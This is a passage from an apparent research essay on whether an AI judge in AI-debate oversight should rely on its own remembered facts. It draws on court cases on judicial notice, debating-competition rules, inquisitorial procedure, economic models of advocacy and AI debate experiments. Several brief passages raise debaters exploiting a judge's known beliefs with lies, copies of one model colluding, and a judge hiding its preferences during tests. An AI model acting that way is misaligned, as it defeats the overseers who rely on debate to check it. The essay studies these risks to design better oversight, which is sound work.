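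In a footnote, Shanker tried the same test on the Dodge. ChatGPT estimated its value at $3,000 to $5,000, at least three times the value that the court had found unproven. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt". ChatGPT answered that it probably was, but that certainty depended on factors such as mileage and condition. When he used the same phrase in the question about Cinnamon, it still answered yes.

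Deahl's rewording was fair because it matched the legal question more closely. But it also shows that a model can sound certain or cautious about the same car depending on what it is asked. An AI judge usually writes its own questions, so it could bias how certain the answers sound without detecting it.

Deahl didn't think ChatGPT was a good measure of common knowledge, because it can also answer questions most people can't. When he asked it about element 41, it correctly answered niobium. He claimed only that a statement's truth is some reason to count it as common knowledge, and that its falsity is a much stronger reason not to. Howard, who joined the majority, approved of how both colleagues had used the tool, because neither had let it make the decision.

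### Something between notice and proof

The strongest case for a looser rule involves a litigant who couldn't get the evidence he needed. Jeffrey Rowe, an Indiana prisoner, took Zantac for acid reflux disease. The prison served meals at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m. but gave him his pills at 9:30 a.m. and 9:30 p.m., more than five hours after one meal and more than six before the next. He said this left him in pain for hours. The only medical testimony came from William Wolfe, a prison doctor and one of the defendants, who said the timing didn't matter because each pill worked for twelve hours. Rowe had no lawyer, and the trial judge refused his requests for one and for an expert. The judge then ruled against him without a trial, which a court may do when there is no genuine dispute about the important facts.

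Posner (2015), in *Jeffrey Rowe v. Monica Gibson*, reversed that ruling for a federal appeals court after reading online that the manufacturer and the Mayo Clinic advise taking this dose 30 to 60 minutes before eating to prevent symptoms. He didn't take judicial notice of this advice because he didn't think it was indisputable. He used it only to support the view that there was a genuine dispute for a trial to settle, and said the prison's side must have a chance to rebut anything found online. He wrote that the law sets a high standard for judicial notice and a low one for letting a witness testify, and asked whether there is "no room for anything in between."

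Judge Hamilton, dissenting in *Jeffrey Rowe v. Monica Gibson*, argued that a judge may use a fact only if the parties have tested it or it is beyond reasonable dispute, and that being close to indisputable isn't enough. Courts order new trials when jurors do their own research, as the juror in *Clark* did, and he saw no reason to treat appeals judges differently. He also thought the court's research made it an advocate for one side. He objected that lawyers would have to prepare for evidence the judge might find as well as for their opponent's, and that nobody had said how much research was enough or how reliable it had to be.

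Hamilton then checked Posner's sources and found that, for long-term patients like Rowe, the Mayo Clinic recommended one 150-milligram pill twice a day and didn't mention meals. This was close to what Wolfe had said. Posner thought that the advice to take one pill in the morning and one at bedtime applied only to prescription-strength pills. Two careful judges therefore read the same reputable website and reached opposite conclusions, which shows that a judge's interpretation of a reliable source can still be open to dispute.

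The court split 4–4 on whether to rehear the case, so Posner's decision stood. But according to Foley & Lardner's *Split Circuit*, the judges who had ruled for Rowe explained in the order that they weren't endorsing internet research and that the result didn't depend on it. Judge Rovner had already taken this position in her concurrence, according to the ABA Journal's *Dissenter blasts Posner's Internet research in inmate's suit over acid reflux treatment*. Posner's middle category therefore has little authority behind it. Martin (2015), in *"Googling" Your Way to Justice*, would keep part of it by letting courts take judicial notice of certain facts early in a case when a litigant without a lawyer is especially vulnerable.

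In Ross's case, Shanker did something similar to Posner. He cited a government landscaping web page to show that common sense can be wrong. The page gives air temperatures under trees as up to 25°F lower than those above nearby blacktop, and Shanker suggested that Ross's car might therefore have been only 73°F inside. The inference is doubtful because the page isn't about parked cars, and Deahl invited his colleagues to test it on the next hot day. But Shanker took no position on whether the page was accurate, and cited it only as a reason for caution.

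A fact used to raise a doubt doesn't need to be as reliable as one used to settle a question. But whether using it is fair to both sides depends on what the doubt leads to. Posner's doubt led to a trial where Wolfe could defend his opinion, but in a criminal appeal, a doubt can end the case. An AI judge that uses a half-remembered fact to doubt Alice's claim treats her fairly if she gets to respond, but not if the doubt immediately makes her lose.

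### A chatbot's estimate in a Dutch court

In June 2024 a judge in the Dutch province of Gelderland used ChatGPT to help estimate how long solar panels from 2009 last. A homeowner said that his neighbour's roof extension had reduced the output of his panels, and the judge needed to know their lifespan to calculate the damages. He estimated 25 to 30 years, "partly on the basis of ChatGPT", and settled on 27.5, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (2024). Some experts put the figure as high as 40, which would add more than twelve years of lost electricity to the claim. A court spokesman said that ChatGPT was one of several sources and hadn't determined the outcome.

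CMS's *Netherlands lower court use of GenAI in a ruling sparks controversy* compares this with earlier Dutch law. A Dutch court generally can't rule against someone based on evidence they haven't had a chance to comment on. There is an exception for facts of common knowledge, which require no specialist knowledge and aren't reasonably open to dispute. In 2008 the Dutch Supreme Court held that appearing in a newspaper doesn't by itself make a fact common knowledge. In 2011 it faulted a court for relying on internet research without letting the person affected respond. So a fact doesn't qualify just because it is easy to find, and the lifespan of a solar panel seems both to require specialist knowledge and to be reasonably open to dispute.

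The judge also used ChatGPT for the average price of electricity. Van Duin and Rietveld (2025), in *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter*, point out that the chatbot couldn't search the web for a current price at the time. They also doubt that showing its answers to the homeowners would have helped much. Unlike a web page, a chatbot's answer doesn't give people an original source to check, especially if nobody knows which version or prompt was used.

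Another Dutch court was stricter when a litigant offered the same kind of evidence. VATupdate's *Judge Dismisses ChatGPT Analysis as Evidence of Breach of Contract* (2026) describes a company that used ChatGPT to show that a business plan was deficient. The judge disregarded the analysis because the company's lawyer hadn't supplied the prompt or explained the setting that controls how random the answers are, and because the analysis covered an incomplete draft of the plan. If debaters have to meet this standard, facts that the AI judge recalls from its own memory probably should too.

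### How debating competitions handle it

Competitive debating faces this problem because the judges are often experienced debaters who know a lot about the topic. In *Is the ideal judge a blank slate?*, Torges (2017) describes three ways to treat a factual claim that a speaker hasn't supported. A blank-slate judge gives it a probability of 100% until someone disputes it. An ignorant judge gives it 50%. A judge who makes an informed estimate gives it whatever probability seems right.

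Torges prefers the informed estimate. Suppose a speaker claims that ending compulsory schooling would cause a nuclear war. A blank-slate judge would accept this unless the other side used some of its time to deny it, so speakers would have a reason to make absurd claims. Treating the nuclear war claim as 50% likely isn't much better.

The 50% rule also undervalues ordinary arguments. If Alice's case depends on five independent claims, each 90% likely, it has a 59% chance of being sound. A judge who gave each claim 50% would put that chance at 3%, so Alice would have to use her turns to prove claims that nobody seriously doubts.

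Torges is unsure whether judges should base the estimate on everything they know or on what an average informed citizen would know. The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) takes the second approach. It asks judges to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter", who follows the news closely but doesn't read specialist literature. This voter knows that Russia is a major oil producer but not how Iraqi troops are moving. Judges should give no credit for a technical idea that a speaker mentions without explaining, even if they understand it themselves. WSDC, the championship for school teams, likewise wants judges with general knowledge who don't let specialist knowledge interfere.

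WUDC tells judges to stay within the material presented unless it clearly contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. Otherwise, an argument that nobody rebuts stands. Judges may assess for themselves how well an argument would have survived rebuttal only as a last resort, when a team had no chance to respond.

The imaginary voter makes the judge predictable. Debaters can't know what a particular judge has read, but they can guess what a regular newspaper reader knows. This predictability would be just as useful for AI debaters, who would otherwise learn from their rewards what the judge privately believes. The standard works less well for finding the truth, because a debating competition rewards persuasion and does no harm if the better speakers are wrong about Iraq. An ordinary voter has never heard of the library function in the thread-safety dispute and would accept Alice's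 claim. A model also may not be able to set aside what it knows, which jurors find hard too.

### A draft rule for an AI judge

A notice rule that draws on these cases could read as follows:

1. The judge may use everyday facts beyond reasonable dispute to understand the debate and weigh what the debaters present.
2. The judge may use an outside fact to settle a point that affects the verdict only if any well-read adult would know it and it is unlikely to have changed since the judge's training cutoff, or if a current source on a list published in advance states it directly.
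3. The judge's confidence is never enough to qualify a fact, but serious doubt disqualifies it.
4. Before relying on such a fact, the judge must give both debaters the fact, its source and date, and the point it bears on, and let them respond.
5. If a debater responds with contrary evidence that the judge can check, the judge must treat the point as disputed and weigh the evidence on both sides.
6. A remembered fact that fails these tests can't decide the verdict, but the judge may withhold a verdict because of it.

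The last clause gives Posner some of the middle ground he wanted. The rule covers only facts, because *Margolin* suggests that a judge who may notice a fact shouldn't also be free to build a new argument on it.

Under the draft, the judge could not use the warning it remembers about the library, because the warning is specialist knowledge and a new release could have made it obsolete. The judge could use the library's official documentation if the developer had listed it and the record gave the installed version. If the record doesn't give the version, the judge should withhold its verdict. A confined judge would approve the patch there and an open judge would reject it, but neither could tell whether it was right.

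Clause 5 requires evidence to dispute a noticed fact because a debater in a zero-sum game has a reason to dispute everything. If a bare denial were enough, the losing side could veto any noticed fact. Unlike Rule 201 in a civil case, the draft never makes a noticed fact conclusive. Courts make such facts final partly to save the time and trouble of proof, and another exchange between two AI systems takes little of either.

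The requirement that a source directly state the fact comes from the disagreement between Posner and Hamilton. The instruction to "take it 30 to 60 minutes before eating" appears on a website, but using it to conclude that Wolfe was wrong about Rowe is an argument, which someone should have the chance to answer.

### Confidence and the training cutoff

The judge's confidence is the wrong test for judicial notice, although a rule allowing any fact it is at least 99% sure of would be simpler. A model can be certain of facts about niobium that few people could confirm from memory, and a debater can't predict which obscure facts the judge is sure of.

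A judge may also be overconfident in a way that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. Suppose it recalls 1,000 facts about software with 99% confidence. Of these, 900 haven't changed since its training, and it is wrong about nine of them. The other 100 have changed, and it recalls the old version of 60. It is then wrong about 69 facts, or nearly 7%, instead of the 1% its confidence implies. A developer who tested it only on facts that hadn't changed would find a 1% error rate and miss the problem. Raising the threshold to 99.9% might not help, because the judge's training data can't show which facts changed later. Excluding the kinds of facts that tend to change would remove most of these errors, but would also exclude some true facts.

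The cutoff also affects what counts as generally known. Rule 201 ties general knowledge to the area the court serves, but an AI judge's general knowledge is also tied to the time when its training text ended. The price of electricity or the name of a minister may have been common knowledge then but have changed since. Under the draft, the judge therefore considers whether a fact is likely to have changed, which it can often work out even when it can't tell whether the fact has. It can safely use the boiling point of water at sea level, for example, but not the latest version number of a software library.

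A judge with an old training cutoff may also reject true claims because they are new. If Alice cites version 9 of the library and the judge has heard only of version 7, her claim may seem obviously made up. The debating manual's exception for wildly implausible claims would then penalize the honest debater. An AI judge should apply that exception only to claims that would have been absurd at any date, and otherwise ask for the source.

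### What disclosure adds

Under Rule 201, a party has to ask to be heard. That works poorly for debaters who see only a verdict, since they can't object to a fact they don't know the judge used. The draft therefore requires automatic disclosure before the ruling. It also makes the judge write down outside facts it might otherwise use without recognising them as such. The advisory committee thought human judges often used facts this way.

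Van Duin and Rietveld's objection limits how much this achieves. If the judge says only that it remembers a warning, Alice and Bob are in the same position as homeowners with a chatbot's answer. If the judge names a page in the documentation, they can open it, check the version and point out a sentence the judge misread. Publishing the list of sources in advance also partly answers Hamilton's complaint that parties would have to prepare for anything a judge might find.

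When no listed source covers the point, disclosure can't help, and the judge can only withhold a verdict. In the earlier example of 100 debates, a judge that ignored its 34 doubts gave ten wrong verdicts. If it withheld a verdict whenever it had a doubt, it would decide 66 debates and get three wrong, which lowers the error rate from 10% to about 4.5%. A developer training debaters might accept losing a third of the debates to get more accurate rewards, but a company waiting to install a patch would still need someone to find out which version of the library it was running.

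## Judges who investigate: inquisitorial procedure and the economics of fact-finding

Someone has to find out which version of the library the company is running, and a judge with access to its files could do so in seconds. Under inquisitorial procedure, the judge is responsible for this kind of work.

Lawyers don't agree on exactly what "adversary" and "inquisitorial" mean, according to the encyclopedia entry *Adversary System*. But few courts let a judge investigate whatever seems interesting and rule on whatever turns up. Fekete (2014), in *Raising Points of Law on the Courts' Own Motion?*, compared civil procedure in seven European countries and found that all of them leave it to the parties to define the dispute, much as American law does. Italy, Switzerland and Hungary also restrict judges from raising their own legal points, with exceptions such as Swiss disputes about children. France,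 Germany, Austria and Belgium let judges raise such points, but a judge must first tell the parties about the point and hear their response before relying on it.

### How France and Germany prevent surprise

French law treats facts more strictly than legal arguments. According to French Business Law's *Article 7 of the French Code of civil procedure*, a translation by a Paris law firm, the judge may not base a decision on facts that are "not in the debate", but may use any fact that is, even if neither side relied on it. Suppose Alice submits a list of the company's installed software to prove something else, and one line, which neither debater mentions, gives the library's version. A judge following article 7 could use that line, but not a warning remembered from elsewhere. An AI judge confined to the record could follow the same rule and read all the evidence, including the parts nobody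 discussed.

Under the old maxim *iura novit curia* ("the court knows the law"), the parties supply the facts but don't have to prove the law. The judge applies the correct legal rule even if their lawyers cited the wrong one. French judges can therefore give the facts a new legal label. Fekete mentions a court that treated a fixed-term employment contract as a permanent one. The parties can prevent this by expressly agreeing on the label.

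The maxim is fair because the law is public, so anybody can look up the rule the judge applies. In a debate, the closest equivalents to the law are logic, mathematics and the debate's published rules. A fact about one software library is more like evidence, even if the judge knows it well.

Even on questions of law, French Business Law's *Article 16 of the French Code of civil procedure* forbids judges to rule on a ground they raised themselves without first inviting the parties to comment. In 1979 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, struck down a provision that let civil courts raise purely legal points on their own, because it threatened the guarantee that both sides get a hearing. In a 1981 case reproduced by Dalloz Étudiant, two creditors were suing a company for fees when it went into liquidation. The appeals court dismissed their claims because insolvency law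 automatically suspended them, a ground the court had raised itself. The Cour de cassation, the highest ordinary court, faulted it for not inviting comments, even though the insolvency rule was mandatory. The Cour de cassation restated article 16 in full in an October 2024 decision published by Dalloz Actualité (2024).

Section 139 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, in the translation on WIPO Lex, a United Nations legal database, requires the court to discuss the facts and the law with the parties and to ask questions so that they complete any incomplete claims. If a party has plainly overlooked a point or thought it unimportant, the court may rely on it only after giving notice and a chance to respond. The same applies when the court sees a point differently from both parties. This last rule closely fits the thread-safety dispute, where Alice says the function is safe, Bob doesn't object,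 and only the judge has doubts.

The court must give this notice as early as possible and record it in the file, which is the only proof that the court gave it. A party who can't answer on the spot may ask for more time, and a court that discovers it has broken the rule must reopen the hearing. According to Fekete, German commentators call this duty the "Magna Charta" of civil procedure. But the judge must speak to both sides together and may not suggest that a party demand more money or add a claim.

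A developer could copy most of section 139 as a disclosure requirement. Requiring written notices would be particularly useful, because auditors could then count how often the judge's own points changed a verdict and how often those points were right.

German civil judges can also gather evidence by ordering an inspection or an expert report without a request from either side. If the court is still unsure about a disputed fact after hearing the evidence, section 448 lets it question the parties (extracts in Wolf, *Legal Evidence in Germany*).

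### Why an investigator needs to know something first

German criminal courts come closer to the popular picture of a judge who investigates. Section 244 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires the court to take evidence on every fact that matters to its decision, even if neither the prosecutor nor the defence asks for it.

*Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaška, 1975) describes how judges in continental Europe took evidence in criminal trials. Before the trial, the judge received a file summarising what each witness was likely to know. At trial, the judge invited the witness to tell the story freely, then asked questions. The prosecution and defence went last, when only "a few informational crumbs" remained. Since 1877 German law has also allowed the lawyers to cross-examine witnesses in the Anglo-American way, but Damaška found that nobody used the provision.

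The judge needs the file because nobody can ask useful questions without knowing something about the case. Damaška makes the same point about American trial judges, who are allowed to ask questions but find it very hard to ask good ones because they arrive knowing nothing about the case.

Background knowledge too unreliable to settle a question can still give a judge good reason to ask it, as with Posner's research into Zantac. A judge that didn't remember the old warning probably wouldn't think to ask which version of the library the company has installed.

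### When rivals tell the judge everything

Economists have asked whether a judge needs to investigate or can rely on the parties to bring out the facts. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) models parties who know the facts and can prove them. The parties may withhold a fact but can't lie about it.

A suspicious decider may need only one party to learn the facts. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, from 1 to 10, and can prove it. A seller with a 10 will prove it. Buyers then realise that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 also proves it, and the same reasoning continues down the scale. But this works only if buyers know that the seller could have proved the quality, just as Bob's silence is informative only if he knew the facts.

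A naive decider, who takes what the parties present at face value and infers nothing from silence, needs the parties to be rivals. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is. In the thread-safety dispute, Alice will show the judge the release notes if the installed version contains the fix, and Bob will if it doesn't, so the judge could get the right answer without knowing anything about software libraries.

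Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decider can need less prior knowledge and less strategic sophistication. This result gives more support than any other in economics to a judge who decides only on the arguments presented. It depends on both debaters knowing the facts and being able to prove them. Bob may have missed the problem in the original dispute, and if so, nothing in the model would make him mention it.

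Better outside information can even leave a judge worse off, because the parties may reveal less. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies parties whose initial beliefs differ from the decision-maker's. Each party expects further evidence to move the decision-maker, on average, towards that party's own view. If proving a fact takes money or effort, a party who expects the decision-maker to learn from another source therefore has less reason to prove it.

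When debaters have a limited number of turns, proving a fact leaves them less room for other arguments. If Alice knows that the judge will look up the version anyway, she can use her turn for something else. That does no harm if the judge looks it up correctly, but it does if the judge relies on a vague memory instead. Kartik and colleagues found no such harm when the burden falls on hiding or falsifying information. It would therefore help to make proving facts easier for debaters, for example by letting them attach documents without using a turn.

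### Who loses when nobody proves anything

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two self-interested parties. Although the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, Shin finds that the adversarial procedure is strictly better, because the arbitrator can decide who loses when the evidence is missing.

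For example, suppose a patch is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Alice finds proof of the truth 80% of the time and Bob 20% of the time, and each shows it only if it helps their side. An investigating judge finds the proof 50% of the time, the average of the two, and otherwise guesses, so the judge is right 75% of the time.

A judge who relies on the debaters can rule against Alice whenever neither proves anything, since she would probably have found proof if the patch were safe. This judge is always right when the patch is unsafe, and is right 80% of the time when it is safe, because that is how often Alice has proof. Overall accuracy is 90%, the same as if the judge had all of Alice's information. This fits a remark in Shin's 1996 working paper that improving an interested party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's doesn't.

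The judge needs to know which debater is better informed. If it wrongly puts the burden of proof on Bob, its accuracy falls to 60%, well below that of the investigating judge. If both debaters find proof half the time, the two procedures are equally accurate, at 75%.

None of this requires the judge to know anything about software. The developer could measure how often each debater finds proof on questions with known answers, then set a default for the judge to follow. The developer would have to repeat the measurement as training changes the debaters.

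### Why two searchers may find more than one

These models assume that somebody already has the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask instead how to get people to look for them. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, give an account of this model that is simple enough to work through with numbers.

Suppose the company can install the patch, scrap it or keep testing. Evidence may exist for installing it and, separately, for scrapping it. If searches find only one kind, the company acts on it. If they find both or neither, the company keeps testing. Each search takes 6 units of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The company can't observe effort or base pay on the evidence, so it can base pay only on the final decision.

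With two advocates, Alice searches for reasons to install the patch and earns a fee only if the company installs it. The company does so only if her search succeeds and Bob's fails, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. A fee of 25 therefore pays her 6 on average, which just covers the cost of her search. Bob gets the same terms to search for reasons to scrap the patch, so the company expects to pay 12 in total, the cost of the two searches.

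Now suppose one neutral investigator does both searches and earns a fee if the company either installs or scraps the patch. With one search, the investigator has a 40% chance of the fee. A second search raises that only to 48%, because it may turn up evidence that cancels the first. For those eight extra percentage points to be worth 6 units of effort, the fee must be 75. The company then expects to pay 36, three times as much for the same information. With x for the chance that a search succeeds and K for its cost, the two fees are:

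$$w_{\text{advocate}}=\frac{K}{x(1-x)}\qquad\qquad w_{\text{investigator}}=\frac{K}{x(1-2x)}$$

If x is one half or more, no fee is large enough, because the second search no longer improves the investigator's chance of being paid. The problem is worse if the investigator can stop partway, because under this contract, an investigator who has found evidence for installing the patch can only lose by looking for evidence against it.

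Beniers and colleagues found a related problem when the two advocates search over a longer period. Once Alice has found something, Bob can no longer get the company to scrap the patch, so he will stop looking unless he also earns something for a stalemate. They solve this by having Bob search second and basing his reward on what Alice has found. In a debate, this would mean giving a critic some credit for showing that a strong-looking case is unproven, even if the critic can't establish the opposite.

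An AI system doesn't need a fee, but a training reward has much the same effect. An investigating model rewarded for reaching a clear verdict would learn not to look for complications. However, unlike Dewatripont and Tirole's employer, a developer could plant flaws in some patches and misleading signs of flaws in others, then reward the investigator for correctly identifying each. Where that is possible, their argument for two advocates is much weaker.

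### Can rivals correct a biased judge?

*Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts out biased and doesn't realise that the parties have selected their evidence. In the model, the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. The patch passes 80% of test runs. Alice reports only the passes and Bob only the failures, and the judge treats their reports as a random sample. Alice and Bob divide a prize worth 125 test runs in proportion to the evidence each reports. Each does best by making 20 runs if the other also makes 20. Alice then reports 16 passes and Bob reports 4 failures, so the judge sees 16 passes in 20 reported results and correctly concludes that the pass rate is 80%. Their selective reporting cancels out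 because the side favored by the truth needs fewer runs to find each piece of evidence.

If the judge starts with a bias against the patch equal to having already seen two failures, Bob no longer needs to produce those two, so he makes 10 runs instead of 20 and reports two failures. Counting the two from the bias, the judge again has 16 passes and four failures, so the bias doesn't change the conclusion. But if the bias equals 20 failures, Bob reports nothing, Alice can't make enough runs to offset the bias, and the judge puts the pass rate at about 55%.

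Bob can adjust to the bias only because he knows about it. In Froeb and Kobayashi's model nobody can fake a test result, so a debater who knows about the bias can respond only by changing how much genuine evidence he presents. The earlier worry that debaters will exploit a judge's known beliefs applies when they can make claims the judge can't check, because they can then work out which lies will succeed. Disclosing the judge's leanings is therefore safer in debates about code that anyone can run than in debates that depend on unsupported testimony.

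In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compare a judge who sees the most favourable evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who averages an ordinary sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator has no reason to be selective, so neither procedure is better in every case.

### Experiments with people

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested how hard people search for facts under each system. In their experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about a gambler who had stabbed his friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down. The question was whether this was self-defence. The students had five chances to buy facts with points, and each further fact cost more than the last. They then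 chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

Half the students represented one side and were told that their pay depended partly on winning. The others had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters also varied whether each student believed the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral, and what share of the facts favoured the student's side (25%, 50% or 75%).

Partisanship made students search harder mainly when most of the facts were unfavourable. When only 25% were favourable, partisan students bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students. When the facts were evenly split or favourable, partisans didn't buy significantly more than neutrals.

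Partisans were also far more selective. Lind and colleagues measured selectivity on an index where 0 means passing on the same mix of facts as the student had found and 1 means passing on only favourable ones. Partisan students scored between 0.81 and 0.97, and neutral students below 0.15. Partisans who thought they faced another partisan were slightly less selective, which the researchers hadn't expected.

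Extra effort by the weaker side can distort what the judge sees. In a partisan pair with lopsided facts, the weaker side bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favourable to it, and the stronger side bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each side passed on only its favourable facts, about 35% of the facts the judge saw would support the weaker side, although only 25% of all the facts did. A judge who counted points would think the case was closer than it was. This is a problem for a judge who forms an overall impression, but it matters less in a debate that ends with a check on one decisive step.

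Block and his co-authors compared the two procedures in a 2000 experiment where one party knew a damaging fact and wanted to keep it hidden. Questioning by an inquisitorial judge was better at bringing out the fact when the opponent had no idea it existed, but adversarial questioning was better when the opponent had a clue. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, also used their data to examine cases where the decisive fact never comes out, because Shin's model predicts that the two procedures will differ there.

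The result about clues suggests that, in AI debate, Bob should question Alice if he can see the same files, because he will know where to look. If Alice has seen files that he hasn't, the judge has more reason to question her itself. But the experimental evidence is thin. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier experiments comparing the two systems, all with human participants.

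### Which assumptions hold for AI debaters?

Nearly all the economic arguments for relying on rival parties assume that the parties can prove what they say. Whether AI debaters can do this depends on the subject and on their tools. Alice can prove which library version is installed by showing the file, but she can't prove that experienced programmers consider the library reliable, even if she describes their opinions convincingly. Giving debaters access to documents and a place to run code would therefore do more to meet this assumption than changing the judge's instructions.

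Instead of requiring proof, *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) considers parties who can lie but lose something by doing so. In that model, only one way of organising communication avoids wasted effort, resists collusion and has no unnecessary complications, and it is adversarial and public. Random audits could penalise AI debaters for lying, but the audits would have to be accurate, because nothing else would discourage lies.

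Debaters' interests are easier to arrange, because a zero-sum reward makes them opposed. But Milgrom and Roberts's argument also requires every possible truth to benefit someone, including the truth that the question has no answer yet. If the judge withholds a verdict when the version is unknown, and both debaters then get nothing, neither gains by pointing out that the version is missing. Giving each debater half the usual reward would solve this, since whichever one expected to lose would then prefer no verdict. The arrangement would still fail if the debaters were copies of one model and colluded.

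Independent sources are harder to find. In Shin's comparison, the parties are useful because one of them may know what the judge doesn't. Two copies of one model with the same documents are equally well informed, and in the earlier example equally informed debaters gave no advantage over a judge who investigated. The developer could make the debaters' knowledge differ by giving them different search tools or by using models from different developers. A judge that looks something up adds an independent source, but one that searches its own memory may only repeat what the debaters learned from the same training text.

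Kobayashi and Froeb's neutral investigator has no stake in the outcome. An AI judge may not be neutral, even though it has no client or legal career. If its training rewarded quick or confident verdicts, it may stop searching too early. If it is a copy of one of the debaters, it may share that debater's preferences as well as its mistakes. A developer can test for the first problem by checking whether the judge finds planted evidence that contradicts what it found first. Testing for shared preferences is much harder, because a model could hide them during the test.

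### The judge who decides too early

Lawyers who defend the adversarial system have long argued that a judge who investigates settles on a theory too soon. In a 1958 report for the bar, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that the early evidence in a case seems to form a familiar pattern, and the judge labels the case before hearing the rest. Two opposing lawyers keep the question open longer, he wrote, because each has a reason to resist the other's label. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested a related claim in 1972 and found that adversarial presentation counteracted bias that a decision-maker brought to the case.

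The difficulty begins with the file that Damaška described. The judge needs a provisional theory to ask good questions, but the theory then influences which questions seem worth asking. It would influence an AI judge's searches in the same way. Suppose six of ten forum posts about the library function report that it works well with several threads, and four report crashes. A judge that remembers the old warning searches for "crash multiple threads", finds the four posts and rules that the function is unsafe. Every post is genuine, and the judge may believe that it has tested its memory against independent evidence.

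The French and German rules partly answer the objection. If the judge must announce its theory before ruling, Alice can attack it, and under the German rule she can do so early, while the judge can still investigate alternatives. The judge may still be reluctant to abandon the theory, but Alice has a reason to show that it is wrong. A silent open judge may settle on a theory just as early, from memory alone, and Alice would never find out. So the objection favors a judge that doesn't investigate only if that judge also keeps its memory out of the verdict.

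Still, if the judge disclosed the four posts, Alice could check that each was genuine and relevant, but she wouldn't learn about the other six or know that the search had been one-sided. The judge should therefore disclose the search terms as well as the results. German courts do something similar with experts. The rules in Wolf's extracts require the court to tell the parties what instructions it has given an expert, and let the parties object to the written report and ask further questions. In a debate, each side could name a search for the judge to run before ruling. Alice would ask for posts reporting that the function works, and the judge would find all six.

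This helps only if Alice thinks of the right search. If she doesn't, the judge may keep its first theory despite every safeguard. Early disclosure also gives a dishonest debater time to build a case around what the judge already suspects. When the debaters have documents or tests to offer, the German practice of speaking up as early as possible seems right, because they can then test a false theory against evidence. If they can offer only assertions, the judge does better to ask a neutral question first and reveal its suspicion after they have answered.

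## Experiments on judges who check claims for themselves

Early experiments on AI debate used questions that the judge couldn't answer from memory. The judge had no relevant knowledge to set aside, so it had to rely on the arguments even without being told to. In later experiments, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and debate helped some judges but not others.

### Hidden stories and shared questions

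In the study by Michael and colleagues, two human debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. Many of the debaters were from New York University's debate team. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

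In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Here too, a tool confirmed which quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, since a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. An AI judge that read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate made up for only part of the disadvantage of not reading it.

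Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used nine sets of questions. In some, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On these, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was more accurate after a debate than when answering alone, though letting the judge read the article worked better still. In others, such as mathematics, coding and graduate-level science, nobody had any hidden material, and the gains mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 was still somewhat more accurate after a debate than alone. Gemini Pro 1.0 also improved, but that could have been chance. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself, were less accurate after a debate than alone.

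These results don't establish that background knowledge interferes with debate. A judge that starts at 50% accuracy can gain 50 points, while one that can already answer 80% of the questions can gain only 20. The questions also differed, and nobody told the judges to ignore what they knew. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training had prepared their judges more for answering questions than for weighing debates. Debate did make Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate, but if anything that counts against confining judges to the arguments presented, because both models would have been more accurate if they had kept their own answers.

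Showing the judge the hidden article adds it to the record, where both debaters can quote it, so it isn't background knowledge either. The advantage of reading the article is therefore a reason to give judges documents, but it doesn't justify trusting their memories.

### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues paired five AI judges with stronger debaters, and every judge saw the full problem and the proposed solution. Three pairs worked on 976 programming problems with hidden tests. The other two worked on ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and the two then argued for two rounds. The judge decided whether the solution was correct. It could trace a program step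 by step but didn't run it. In the consultancy comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that always gives the same verdict. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves them all, its accuracy is 75%, although it hasn't caught a single error. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of correct solutions that it approves):

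$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The judge that approves everything gets 0.86 for the first and 0 for the second, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

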